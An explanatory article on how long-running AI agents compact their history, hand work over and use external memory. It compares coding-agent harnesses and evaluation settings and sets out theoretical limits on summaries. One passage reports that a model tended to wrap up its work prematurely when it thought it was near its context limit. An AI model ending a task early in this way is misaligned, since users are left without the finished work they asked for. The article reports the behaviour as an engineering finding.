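# Handoff summaries, context compaction and external memory in long-running AI agents

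## What an agent carries from one stage of a task to the next

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. An agent's job can take hundreds of steps, and the written record often becomes longer than the model can read at once. The agent then continues from something shorter. A *handoff summary* describes the earlier work for the agent or session that takes over. A *scratchpad file* holds notes the agent wrote while working, and an *external memory* stores old material where the agent can search for it. *Context compaction* means replacing part or all of the record with a shorter text so the agent can continue.

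All of these methods can lose information, though the loss is sometimes harmless or even helpful. Engineers care which losses do harm because they want agents to finish long jobs. Evaluators testing whether a model could carry out a long and dangerous task care too, since they may split the task into pieces and start each one from a summary of the work before it.

### The agent loop and the context window

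A language model turns one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) into another. Everything else an agent does depends on its *harness*, the software that runs the model's tools and decides what text the model receives at each step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. If the model requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer, a message with no tool call.

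The *accumulated context* is the growing record of instructions, actions, tool results and reasoning. Codex sends the whole record again at each call, mainly so that OpenAI's server does not have to store the conversation between calls. Every prompt therefore begins with an exact copy of the previous one.

The *context window* limits what an agent can carry from one stage to the next. It is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can handle in one call, including its own output. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists 1 million tokens for the newer Claude models and 200,000 for the others. Long tasks can use a lot of that space. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one coding model averaged 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on SWE-rebench, a collection of software repair tasks. That is about 52,000 tokens a turn, so the total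 probably counts the same history again each time the harness resends it.

Models also become less accurate as their input grows, well before the window is full, which researchers call *context rot*. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) call the smaller limit beyond which quality drops too far the "effective context window". They also point out that agents often keep the full transcript on disk. Going back to it at every step, however, would be slow and expensive. By their estimate, a new 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes with Claude Fable 5, a large Anthropic model. Most deployed agents therefore carry the shortened text forward and build each later summary on the one before.

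### Environment state and context

Suppose that a company asks an agent to repair a billing program whose invoices sometimes come out a cent too high. The job has four stages:

1. The agent finds the fault. It reproduces the error and traces it to a function that rounds a price twice.
2. It designs a fix. It first considers changing the rounding in a shared library, discovers that a tax report relies on that library, and settles on a change to the invoice module alone.
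3. It writes the fix.
4. It runs the program's tests and corrects its work until they pass.

By the end of stage two, the files on disk have not changed. The location of the fault, the rejected design and the chosen one exist only as text in the agent's context. By the end of stage three, the new code is in the repository (the project's store of files), where any agent can read it even if the earlier text is lost. The reason for leaving the shared library alone may still exist only in that text.

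Two things can pass from one stage to the next. One is the *environment state*, which is the files, running programs, database entries and accounts that exist outside the context at a given moment. The other is the text the harness gives the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system built around this separation. Commands run in one component, a separate log stores every session event, and the harness selects which parts of the log to place in the context window.

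Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how much of the progress on a coding task is preserved in the environment alone. They took successful runs, rebuilt the repository as it stood a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and let an agent continue with the task instruction but no history. From the three-quarter point, the agent succeeded in 71.9% of cases, compared with 15.6% for an agent given the original, unedited repository. Part of the gap arose because the second agent had to do the entire task in the few actions remaining at that point. At the one-quarter point, when only 30% of the runs had edited a file, the two rates were much closer, at 66.7% and 48.5%.

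Dropping information may be unsafe even when an agent could look it up again. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications whose stored data the agent can query at any time. Agents still passed a smaller share of tasks as the context budget shrank.

The text and the environment can also disagree. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) call the text the "record" and the environment the "world", and note that nothing guarantees the record is correct about the world. In one of their benchmarks, agents declared 1,074 episodes finished. In 393 of these, the environment held a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as set. A later agent that relies on such a confirmation has no reason to check the value.

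### Four ways to begin a stage

Each row below shows the billing job at the start of stage three, when the agent has chosen a design but has not yet written any code. The environment is the same in every row, and only the text differs.

| Starting condition | What the model can read |
|---|---|
| Accumulated context | The instruction and the full record of stages one and two |
| Fresh context | The instruction alone; the agent must inspect the code again |
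| Handoff summary | The instruction and a short account: the invoice module rounds twice, fix it there, leave the shared library alone |
| Summary plus notes or searchable memory | The same account, and a notes file or a search tool for the details behind it |

The first row is what experimenters call a *full-history continuation*, the control for judging a summary. The last row covers a wide range of designs. For example, *Context engineering* (He, 2026) treats memory files, compaction and clearing old tool results as methods a developer can combine.

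Giving an agent a fresh context clears its record of earlier work but leaves the files as they are, so an agent given one at stage four finds the new code already in place. Starting the whole job over also restores the original files.

### The gap and its sign

Let *e* be an environment state. The *gap* at *e* is

gap(*e*) = P(success | fresh context, *e*) − P(success | accumulated context, *e*).

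If agents complete stage three 30% of the time from a fresh context and 45% of the time with the full record, the gap is −15 percentage points. A positive gap means the record made agents less likely to complete the stage.

Both sides of the comparison need the same model, instruction, tools and action budget. The budget matters because a fresh agent spends its first actions rereading code, and a tight limit can turn that delay into a failure. Different histories can also lead to the same environment state. An agent may find the rounding fault in ten steps or after forty wrong guesses and leave identical files either way. The gap must therefore be measured for a particular record or averaged over the records that agents produce.

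Context rot is one good reason to expect a positive gap in some cases. Another is that a record full of failures can lead to more of them. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines agents built on small models, which often repeat a call that has just failed. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) models a task as a chain of tool calls, each with the same base chance of error, which rises once the context contains a failed attempt. On data from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, the assumption that attempts are independent predicts success within three attempts on 98.6% of tasks, but the actual figure was 81.2%. Yang's model matches the actual figure if the error rate per step rises 7.1-fold after a failure. This fit alone does not prove that the failed attempts in the context caused the shortfall. Tasks of unequal difficulty would produce a similar one, because a model that fails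 a hard task once will probably fail it again from a clean start.

Anthropic ran into another form of the problem while building applications with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model tended to wrap up its work early when, by its own estimate, it was nearing its context limit. Clearing the context window and starting a new agent from a structured handoff fixed this, but shortening the history in place did not. The behaviour largely disappeared with the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic came to regard the resets as "dead weight". A gap measured on one model may therefore not apply to its successor.

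The gap may be negative because the record contains information that a fresh agent needs. In the billing job, a fresh agent at stage three doesn't know where the fault is or why it should leave the shared library alone, so it may repeat the diagnosis or write the fix that breaks the tax report. According to *When History Is Multimodal* (2026), discarding the history can help when stale text keeps the agent from trying a new approach, but it also removes evidence that the agent needed to combine across segments of the work.

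That loss can be large in web research, because the web stores none of the agent's progress. On such tasks, Chen and colleagues found that agents without any history succeeded in 26.9% of cases from the one-quarter point and 7.4% from the three-quarter point. The same model had solved each of these tasks in all three complete runs. Some of the drop occurred because the agents with no history had only the remaining actions to work with, but the gap here is very probably negative and large.

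Other experiments shorten the record without removing it, and in most of these, agents also do better when they keep more of it. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared one model, Claude Opus 4.8, with context windows of 1 million and 200,000 tokens and the same external workspace. The larger window led by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 points after twelve. *T1* (2026) reports a similar result from an accident during the training of a terminal agent. A settings mismatch caused 98.3% of attempts at a full summary to fail, which left the agents with a short fragment of their history. They repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

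*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares agents' performance on tasks of increasing length when they have their natural history, a compressed version, or a version padded with extra text. Agents did best with the natural history at every task length. As tasks got longer, success fell faster with compression and at about the same rate with padding. On those tasks, the decline seems to come from the number of dependent steps, which a shorter context does not reduce, more than from the length of the text. If text length were the main cause, padding should have made the decline steeper and compression should have made it gentler.

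### Why evaluators test one stage at a time

Suppose a weak model completes the first half of the billing job, finding the fault and designing the fix, once in 20 attempts. Given a sound design, it also completes the second half once in 20 attempts, so it completes the whole job once in 400. If an evaluator runs the whole job 100 times, there is a 78% chance that every run fails, and about 95 of the runs will end in the first half and give no information about the second.

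In a *stage trial*, the evaluator can start an agent partway through the job and stop it when it passes or fails the next stage. Evaluators call this the milestone method. If the two halves of a task are equally long, a hundred trials of each take about as long as a hundred complete runs, and should yield around five successes per half. Multiplying the two observed success rates estimates the true success rate of 0.25% for the whole task with a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for the complete runs. Needing fewer runs matters most for the tasks that worry evaluators, where a single run may take hours and a success rate of one in several hundred is still worth knowing.

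For the four stages of the billing job, with S₁ to S₄ standing for success at each, the rule is

P(job) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁, S₂) × P(S₄ | S₁, S₂, S₃).

As a statement about probability, this is exact for any job whose stages must all succeed in order, provided that each later rate is averaged over the environment states and contexts in which agents actually reach that stage. A stage trial starts instead from a *seed*, the environment state and text that the evaluator supplies. A faithful seed includes many details. For example, the snapshots in *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) store the transcript, the state of the agent's workspace, the remaining budgets of tool calls and tokens, and the random state of the simulated user. Small omissions are easy to make. In their AppWorld experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues restored the database and the transcript but not the variables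 in the first agent's running program.

When the second stage starts from a summary instead of the transcript, any change the summary makes to the agent's performance carries into the estimate made by multiplying the stages' success rates. If the summary halves the second stage's success rate, the estimate for the whole task falls from one in 400 to one in 800, and an evaluator of a dangerous task would report half the true risk.

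## How agents compact their history and hand work over

In most coding agents, the harness has a model summarize the history once it passes a certain length, then builds a shorter context around the summary and lets the agent continue. How much the summary affects the agent's chances of success depends on what the model is told to include, what else the harness keeps and what it discards. Several developers publish their prompts, default settings or source code, so outsiders can check many of these steps.

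### One compaction, step by step

Compaction starts at a token threshold, which must be below the full context window because the history, the instruction to summarize and the finished summary must all fit into one call. Anthropic's server-side compaction has a default threshold of 150,000 tokens, according to its documentation, *Compaction*. OpenAI lets developers choose the threshold and uses 200,000 in its sample code. A single large tool result can still push the history past the full window. In that case, *Trim compaction input (#10374)*, a change to the source code of OpenAI's Codex, deletes the newest items that Codex generated until the rest fits, so the summary can't include anything from them.

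Length triggers compaction, so it can interrupt an agent in the middle of a stage. Tirmazi and colleagues describe an agent that patches a file and runs the tests, but the test output is so long that the harness compacts the history before the model has responded to it. Unless the shortened context includes the failures, the agent has to run the tests again to find out what went wrong. In a cookbook example from Anthropic, the harness instead waits until the current turn and its tool calls have finished. Faulty counting can also start compaction too early. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the company's client-side toolkit, which runs inside the developer's own program, may count a conversation of 63,000 tokens as 334,400 after a web search, because it also counts text that the search tool reread internally.

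The harness then sends a model the history and an instruction to summarize it. The default instruction for Anthropic's server-side service is a short paragraph requesting anything helpful, such as the state of the work, next steps and lessons learned. The client-side toolkit has a longer one, with headings for the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. The discoveries section covers the reasons for decisions and the approaches that failed. Developers can write their own instruction for the server-side service, but it replaces the default entirely, so a developer who supplies only a line about preserving code snippets loses the request for next steps.

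*Context Compaction Research* (badlogic, 2025) reproduces the prompts of several coding agents. Codex's prompt covers progress, key decisions, constraints, remaining work and critical data, but does not mention the reasons for decisions. The prompt of OpenCode, an open-source agent, does mention them. A summary of the billing job that follows Codex's prompt could therefore leave out the tax report.

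Compaction usually keeps the standing instructions and tool descriptions word for word, since the harness sends them with every call. Harnesses differ more in how they treat the user's messages. The first version of compaction in Codex, which OpenAI's developers added in *feat: context compaction*, kept all of them alongside the summary. By December 2025, badlogic found, Codex kept only the most recent ones, up to 20,000 tokens. Anthropic's threshold service drops every message before the summary, so the agent keeps only as much of the original request as the summary restates. A developer can pause the process and put recent messages back. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends a newer service that lets the developer choose when to compact and keep the last few turns intact.

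Codex's rule protects what the user wrote, but not the agent's conclusions or tool results. If an agent works alone from a single request, what it has learned survives compaction only if it is in the summary or the environment.

The harness then assembles the new context, which in Codex consists of the initial instructions, the retained user messages and the summary. Codex adds a fixed preface that attributes the summary to "another language model", even if the same model wrote it, and states that the tools are still as that model left them. Anthropic's client-side toolkit has no such preface. In its documentation's example, a single message in the model's own voice replaces a history of nearly 100,000 tokens, and the new context is 2,000 to 3,000 tokens long.

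At the next compaction, the summary is itself part of what the model summarizes. If *H*₁, *H*₂ and *H*₃ are successive stretches of work and *C* is the compaction method, the summaries are

*S*₁ = *C*(*H*₁), *S*₂ = *C*(*S*₁, *H*₂), *S*₃ = *C*(*S*₂, *H*₃).

If *S*₁ omits a fact from the first stretch, that fact cannot appear in *S*₂ unless the agent comes across it again, for example by rereading a file. If each compaction had an independent 90% chance of keeping a particular fact, the fact would have a 59% chance of surviving five compactions. Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

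### Five ways to shorten a history

Tirmazi and colleagues divide compaction methods into *selection*, which keeps some pieces of the history unchanged and drops the others, and *generation*, which produces new text. Selection can leave out something important. A generated summary can cover more of the history in the same space, but it can contain errors.

The simplest form of selection is to drop the oldest turns. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, has a function for this, and OpenAI's Assistants API can either keep a set number of recent messages or cut from the middle. The method is fast and takes little compute because no model has to write anything. *Context Compression for LLM Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, describes truncation as a bet that the missing text won't be needed later. That looks like a poor bet for the billing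 job, where the agent finds the fault at the start and needs its location much later.

A harness can instead clear old tool results and leave the rest of the history alone. Tool results, such as file contents and search listings, often take up most of the space, and the agent can usually get them again. Anthropic's version starts clearing at 100,000 tokens by default. It keeps the three most recent tool results and replaces each older one with a placeholder. The older calls stay visible, so the model can still see that it opened a file. OpenCode keeps the latest 40,000 tokens of tool output and deletes older output only if that frees more than 20,000 tokens.

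Providers store the processed form of a prompt's opening so that they don't have to process it again at every call. Clearing text near the beginning makes the stored copy useless, so Anthropic lets developers set a minimum amount to clear each time.

A model-written summary can carry forward conclusions from the whole history, including the parts the harness is about to delete. However, this relies on the summarizing model to select the right information. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that the model must write the summary before anyone knows what the agent will need from it.

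Providers now sell compaction as a service that runs on their own servers. Anthropic's service has Claude write the summary and returns it in a special block. OpenAI's returns an encrypted item, which its documentation calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", sometimes with items from the earlier context. How a developer uses the service can change what the agent can do afterwards. OpenAI's automatic compaction keeps the description of a tool added partway through a conversation, but a developer who requests compaction explicitly has to supply the description again.

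The most drastic option is a full restart from a handoff note. When badlogic examined Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, it had no automatic compaction. The user stated a goal for the next task, and a second model extracted the relevant information from the current conversation into the first message of a new one. The goal helped the second model judge what the next agent would need.

A restart can work almost exactly like an ordinary summary. The first version of Codex's compaction, for example, also started a new conversation containing only the user's messages and the summary. The two differ mostly in when they happen and how much recent text the harness carries over. Those details can still affect behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, needed a restart to stop wrapping up early. A stage trial that begins from a summary is also a full restart, even if the deployed agent would have kept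 its latest turns.

### How four coding agents do it

The table compares Codex with Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. It draws mainly on Tirmazi and colleagues, with prompt details from badlogic.

| Agent | When it summarizes | What it tries first | What the summary looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | At a token threshold that varies by model | Nothing | A handoff summary, or an encrypted item from OpenAI's server |
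| Claude Code | Near the end of the window | Compressing large tool outputs | An account of finished work, current work, files, next steps and the user's requests |
| Gemini CLI | At a percentage of the window that the user can change | Nothing | A structured snapshot in XML, a format with labelled fields |
| OpenCode | When the conversation outgrows the usable window | Deleting old tool outputs, as a separate process | An account of the work, with technical decisions and the reasons for them |

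Sources disagree about how Codex compacts its history. Tirmazi and colleagues, who examined version 0.125.0, describe one method for every model. *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (2026) and *Codex CLI Context Management Research*, both by outsiders, describe two. With models hosted by OpenAI, Codex calls the company's server and receives an encrypted item. With other models, it produces a readable summary using the published prompt. OpenAI's documentation describes such a server function, so the two-method account is probably right for at least some versions. If so, the published prompt may be a poor guide to how Codex compacts history when it runs on OpenAI's own models.

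According to *OpenAI Codex 上下文压缩源码剖析*, a Chinese analysis of the source code, when Codex restores its initial instructions to the context depends on how compaction was triggered. If compaction runs automatically in the middle of a turn, Codex puts them back at once, just before the last user message. After a manual compaction, it waits until the next turn.

Sources disagree about how full the context window must be before Claude Code compacts it. Badlogic's notes put the threshold at about 95% of the window. Two unofficial descriptions give lower figures for a window of 200,000 tokens, about 167,000 in *Context & Autocompact* and about 180,000 in *auto compaction*. Both mention that Claude Code reserves 20,000 tokens for the summary. The formula in *auto compaction* also subtracts room for the model's next output, which would bring the true threshold below 180,000 and may explain the difference.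 Users can also change the threshold. According to *Context & Autocompact*, Claude Code stops trying to compact for the rest of the session after three failures in a row. Differences in settings or failed compactions could therefore leave two runs of the same agent continuing from quite different texts.

### Compaction in Inspect

Evaluators face the same choices when they test a model. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), offers five compaction strategies. By default, each starts when the input reaches 90% of the context window. UK AISI's *Compaction* describes them as follows:

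| Strategy | What the model can read afterwards |
|---|---|
| Trim | The system and input messages, and 80% of the conversation |
| Edit | The conversation without its older reasoning and tool results; the latest three tool results stay |
| Summary | The system and input messages, and a model-written summary of the rest |
| Native | Whatever the provider's own compaction service returns |
| Auto | The provider's version if one exists, and otherwise a summary |

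UK AISI recommends the automatic strategy for most purposes. It is convenient, but it can apply different compaction methods to different models. If an evaluator compares an OpenAI model with an open-weight model on a long task, the OpenAI model may continue from OpenAI's encrypted item and the open-weight model from a summary it wrote itself. A difference in their scores could then come from the compaction methods as well as from the models.

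The evaluator also chooses the *compactor*, the model that writes the summary. The *executor* is the model that continues the task. Inspect uses the tested model for both unless the evaluator names another compactor, and the sample code uses GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, as the compactor. The executor could do worse if a weaker compactor leaves out something it needs, or better if a stronger one works out part of the solution in the summary.

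If Inspect has no context window size for a model, it issues a warning and assumes 128,000 tokens, so compaction begins at 115,200 tokens even if the model's window holds a million. Software updates can also change what a default setting does. In the February 2026 version of UK AISI's *Compaction*, the automatic strategy by default warned the model to save important information to memory files before a summary, but not before compaction by the provider. By May, the same default produced a warning in both cases. An evaluator who repeated an old experiment with the same settings but newer software could therefore give the agent an extra chance to take notes.

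In effect, an evaluation measures a model together with its harness, which includes the compaction method. A score for a long task is hard to interpret without knowing the compaction strategy, the threshold, the compactor and the software version. Inspect's records can mislead readers because the software stores the complete history and shortens only what it sends to the model. A fact may therefore appear in the evaluator's transcript long after the agent has lost access to it.

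### The billing job after compaction

The agent repairing the billing program has reached the end of stage two, with a design but no new code. In this example, its history contains six tool calls and two written conclusions, and the harness now clears all but the latest three tool results. The right-hand column shows what remains.

| Step in the original history | Text that remains |
|---|---|
| Run the failing invoice test | The command, with a placeholder for its output |
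| Open the invoice module | The command, with a placeholder for the code |
| Conclude that the module rounds each price twice | The full conclusion |
| Open the shared rounding library | The command, with a placeholder for the code |
| Search for other programs that use the library | The command and the results |
| Open the tax report | The command and the code |
| Conclude that changing the library would break the tax report, so the fix belongs in the invoice module | The full conclusion |
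| Open the invoice tests | The command and the code |

This agent's context still includes where the fault is and why it should leave the library alone. The agent has lost the code it needs to edit, but it can reopen the invoice module with one call. The result would be worse if both conclusions existed only in the model's reasoning, because Inspect's edit strategy clears older reasoning before any tool results.

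Now suppose that the harness uses a model-written summary with the headings from Anthropic's client-side toolkit. A good one might read:

> Task overview: Invoices sometimes come out a cent too high. Fix the fault and make the tests pass.
>
> Current state: No files have been changed. The invoice module rounds each price twice.
>
> Important discoveries: Changing the shared rounding library would also fix the invoices, but the tax report relies on the library's current behaviour.
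>
> Next steps: Remove the second rounding in the invoice module, then run the tests.
>
> Context to preserve: Do not change the shared library.

The summary is much shorter than the cleared history and contains everything the agent needs to start writing. It has no code or test output, so the agent must open the files again. Its contents also depend on the compactor's judgement. Another summary under the same headings might give the location of the fault and the chosen fix but leave out the tax report. That would probably be enough for stage three, but if the tests failed in stage four, the agent might decide to change the shared library after all.

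Prompts and documentation show what a developer requested, but a model may follow the request badly, so they don't show which of these summaries an agent will get. Anthropic describes its client-side compaction as less suitable for tasks that need precise recall of early details or exact values for many variables, but gives no failure rates. Even a complete summary helps only if the executor acts on it, which an evaluator can learn only by watching the agent continue. OpenAI's items are encrypted, so an outsider has no text to check and must judge what the agent remembers from what it does next.

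## Theoretical limits on what a short summary can preserve

A summary may lack something the agent needs because the compactor kept the wrong details, or because the summary had no room for everything that could matter later, however it was worded. Results from control theory and computer science help distinguish these cases. They give conditions under which a short text can replace the whole history and, for some tasks, the minimum size of that text.

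### When a summary can replace the history

Let *H* be the full history, *S* the summary and *e* the environment state. For a given model, the summary is *sufficient* if

P(success | *S*, *e*) = P(success | *H*, *e*).

As with the gap between fresh and accumulated contexts, the instruction, tools and action budget must also be the same on both sides.

Statisticians call a summary of data a *sufficient statistic* if it keeps everything the data can reveal about the quantity they want to estimate. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times to estimate how often it lands heads. If the tosses are independent, the number of heads is sufficient, and the statistician can throw away the order. But a short record is sufficient only for particular questions, and the count is little help to someone who wants to know how the 37th toss landed.

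An agent has to choose actions as well as answer questions. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) study this problem for a decision-maker that sees only part of its environment in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*. They define an *information state* as a compressed version of the history that, for any action the agent might take next, gives the same expected reward as the full history and the same probabilities for what the compressed version will be one step later. An agent that plans optimally from an information state does exactly as well as one that plans optimally from the full history.

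Subramanian and colleagues give the example of a machine that wears out. An agent can keep the machine running or pay to inspect it, and after an inspection it can repair or replace the machine. Between inspections it can't see how worn the machine is. They note that the agent needs only two facts from its record: the machine's condition after the last inspection or repair, and the time since then.

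An agent can't discard a fact merely because it has no immediate use, since an information state must be enough to predict its own next version. One such fact in the billing job is that the tax report relies on the shared library.

Summaries written in ordinary language will rarely meet these conditions exactly. Subramanian and colleagues therefore define an *approximate* information state, whose predictions may be slightly wrong, and prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose by planning from it. The errors add up over the remaining steps. Suppose the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, so expected reward equals the chance of success. If the predictions are off by at most 0.1 percentage points at each of 100 steps, the agent's estimate of its chance of success can be off by about 10 points. The plan it chooses can then be about 20 points less likely to succeed than the best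 one, because it may overrate a bad plan by 10 points and underrate a good one by 10. This is the worst case, and the real loss may be far smaller.

### How much information the rest of a task needs

Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, measure in bits how much a summary must preserve. They treat two histories as interchangeable if the agent should produce the same outputs after either one, whatever happens next. A summary needs only to identify which group of interchangeable histories the agent's history belongs to, which takes log₂ *N* bits if there are *N* groups.

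In one example, an agent has investigated a time-zone bug and must now name the file to edit and decide whether a function should return times with or without a zone. The investigation could have gone six ways, which lead to four different pairs of answers. The agent therefore needs 2 bits from its history, however many files it opened.

The same count for the billing job can also be very small. If the fault could be in any of 64 modules, and the shared library is either safe or unsafe to change, there are 128 combinations. Identifying one of them takes 7 bits, which is less than a computer normally uses to store one letter. A real summary is much longer, partly because the next agent has to understand it.

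What an agent must keep depends on what it may have to answer later. If it reads a series of numbers and will have to report the largest, it can keep the largest so far and forget the rest. But if it may have to report any of the numbers by its label, it must keep them all. Mehrotra and colleagues tested models on such a lookup task with 16 stored values. The models answered 99.7% of questions correctly when they could see all 16 values and 9.2% when they could see only the latest two, although they still made almost no mistakes on those two.

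### Compaction as a message to a later reader

Tirmazi and colleagues describe compaction as two games, one for selection and one for generation. In both, the compactor must finish before it receives the later question.

In the *context selection game*, an adversary first sets the items in the history, such as error messages or design decisions, and their sizes. The compactor then chooses which items to keep within a fixed budget. A question then arrives, and the score depends on how well the retained items answer it. In the *context generation game*, the compactor can write any message that fits the budget, and a later reader answers the question from it. Copying items is one way to write a message, so every selection method is also a generation method.

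The generation game is an older computer science problem, *one-way communication*, in different terms. Alice holds some data, and Bob holds a question about it that she hasn't seen. She sends him one message, and he must answer without asking her for anything more. The *one-way communication complexity* of the problem is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error rate at or below a chosen level.

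Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this length equals the smallest workable budget for a generated summary. Any compaction method becomes a communication method with the same message length and the same errors if Alice runs the compactor and Bob runs the later reader. Any communication method likewise becomes a compaction method if the compactor does what Alice does and the reader does what Bob does. A shorter summary would therefore give a shorter message, and vice versa. The equivalence also holds for methods that make random choices, because it holds for every outcome of those choices.

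The result is useful because mathematicians have already worked out the communication complexity of many kinds of question. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of an agent that records which outside software packages a repository uses. A user later supplies a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the repository uses any of them. The list might contain just one package, and it could be any package, so the agent can always answer correctly only if the summary determines exactly which packages the repository uses. For 1,000 packages out of a million possible ones, their formula gives a minimum of about 10,000 bits, or 1.2 kilobytes. A better summarization prompt can't lower that figure. The agent could still avoid the problem by rereading the repository's package list, because the bound applies only to what the agent can learn from the summary.

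### Why selection can need more space

Suppose the billing program has 1,024 tests, and the agent's history contains the name of each one that failed. A later model call has to list the failures exactly. A generated message can record the results with one bit per test, in the order the tests appear in the repository, with a 1 for each failure. That takes 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes, regardless of which tests failed.

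A selection method can only keep or drop the names. Each name takes at least 10 bits, the minimum needed to tell 1,024 tests apart. If no test failed, there is nothing to keep, so an empty selection must mean no failures. If one test failed, the compactor must keep its name, because an empty selection would mean that none did. If two failed, it must keep both names, because either name alone would mean that only that test failed. The same reasoning applies to any number of failures, up to all 1,024, which takes 10,240 bits.

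Tirmazi and colleagues prove the general result that, for this kind of question about a set of *n* possible items, where *n* is a power of two, generation needs *n* bits and selection needs at least *n* log₂ *n*. These are the budgets needed to cover every case. If only three tests failed, their names would take 30 bits, while the row of ones and zeros would still take 1,024. The definition of selection is also strict, because the order of the retained items may not convey any information. Tirmazi and colleagues leave open which other questions have such a gap and how large it can be.

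### A test with 15,000 web addresses

Experimenters can compare a real compaction service with the theoretical minimum only on a type of question for which that minimum is known. Tirmazi and colleagues chose *set membership*, the question of whether a given item was on a list.

A *Bloom filter* is a compact data structure for checking whether an item is on a list. It begins as a row of zeros. To add an item, a program calculates several positions in the row from the item's text and changes those positions to 1. To check an item, it calculates the same positions and tests whether they all contain a 1. The filter never rejects an item that is on the list, but it sometimes accepts one that isn't, because other items have already set the same positions to 1.

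A Bloom filter needs about 1.44 × log₂(1/ε) bits for each listed item, where ε is the share of unlisted items that it wrongly accepts. At an error rate of 1%, that is 1.44 × 6.64, or about 9.6 bits. A filter for 15,000 items therefore takes about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, however long the items are. This is close to the best possible, because any method that accepts every listed item needs at least 6.64 bits per item to guarantee the same error rate for every possible list.

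Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the context of Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's compaction service summarized them. They told the compactor that all later questions would be about whether an address was on the list, and that it could use any representation that would reduce errors. They then tested 200 addresses, half of which were on the list, each in a separate request that contained only the summary and the question. They ran the test three times with different samples, and as a control they asked the same kind of questions with the whole list still in the context.

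| Condition | Size of text (thousands of bits) | Unlisted addresses accepted | Listed addresses rejected | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, run 1 | 14.3 | 4% | 97% | 50.5% |
| Summary, run 2 | 13.6 | 28% | 79% | 53.5% |
| Summary, run 3 | 14.8 | 48% | 63% | 55.5% |
| Full list | 7,280 | 0% | 4% | 2% |

Random guessing gives an error rate of 50%, which would typically vary by about 3.5 percentage points in a run of 200 questions, so none of the three runs is clearly different from guessing. In the control, Opus 4.8 could answer the questions when it had the list, so the errors came from information lost in compaction.

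The summaries describe the kinds of addresses on the list, such as fake PayPal pages and sites about Canadian hockey, and include a plan to judge each address by its resemblance to that description. This could not separate listed addresses from unlisted ones, because the unlisted addresses came from the same collection and fitted the description just as well.

Size accounts for only part of the failure. Each summary had slightly less than one bit per address, about a tenth of the space of the 1% Bloom filter. A Bloom filter as small as the summaries would have been wrong on only about a third of the questions, and the theoretical minimum is about a quarter. But to write such a filter without running code, a model would have to calculate thousands of positions correctly, and the later reader would have to decode them. Tirmazi and colleagues leave open whether a language model can decode them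 reliably.

A list of arbitrary items is very hard to summarize. In a list of 15,000 addresses, knowing 14,999 reveals very little about the last one, and there is no reason to expect one address to matter more than another. The history of a software repair is easier to summarize because it contains a lot of repetition, and the location of the fault will probably matter more than the twentieth file the agent opened. A coding agent could also save a long list to a file and search it later.

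In other ways, the test was easier for the service than it could have been. Web addresses share domains and patterns that a good method could use to save space, and the compactor had information about the type of question that would follow. Tirmazi and colleagues present the result as a snapshot of one service with one model on one kind of task. It doesn't measure how often ordinary summaries lose facts, which would require an audit of real ones. The result is still a reason for caution with tasks that resemble the test. For example, an agent that has to remember which of several thousand customer records it has processed shouldn't rely on a prose summary.

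### Information present and information used

A compactor writes its summary from the history, so the summary can't add any information about the past. An ideal agent would therefore never do better with a summary than with the full history, because from the history it could write the same summary itself and act on that alone.

Real models don't use a long record perfectly. Even in the control, with all 15,000 addresses in its context, Opus 4.8 failed to recognize 4% of the listed ones. A summary contains less information than the full record, but it can raise an agent's chance of success by making the information it keeps easier to use.

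Suppose that the next stage depends on a single fact. The history always contains it, but the model finds and applies it only 70% of the time. The summary preserves the fact 90% of the time, and the model then applies it 95% of the time, so the agent succeeds in 85.5% of cases with the summary and 70% with the full history. If a stronger model could apply the fact 95% of the time from the full history, the same summaries would lower its success rate by 9.5 percentage points.

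Whether compaction helps may therefore depend as much on the model as on the summary. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) hints at this. It tested small models on recall from recorded sessions, and only the smallest, with 1.2 billion parameters, did better with compaction than with the full history.

The two effects can also cancel out, so equal success rates with the summary and the history don't prove that the summary preserved everything relevant. A model may do as well with the summary because the shorter text is easier to use, which makes up for the missing facts. The summary is then sufficient for that model under the definition above, but a model that reads long records well might still do worse with it than with the history.

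Restoring missing information can show whether its absence caused an agent to fail after compaction. Mehrotra and colleagues tested this in a task where agents stored results and later had to recall them, but could see only the latest four of the eight results they might be asked about. On questions about a missing result, accuracy averaged 11.3% across four models. It rose to 100% when the experimenters restored the result. When they instead added an irrelevant value of the same length, accuracy was 0%, so the length of the added text can't explain the improvement.

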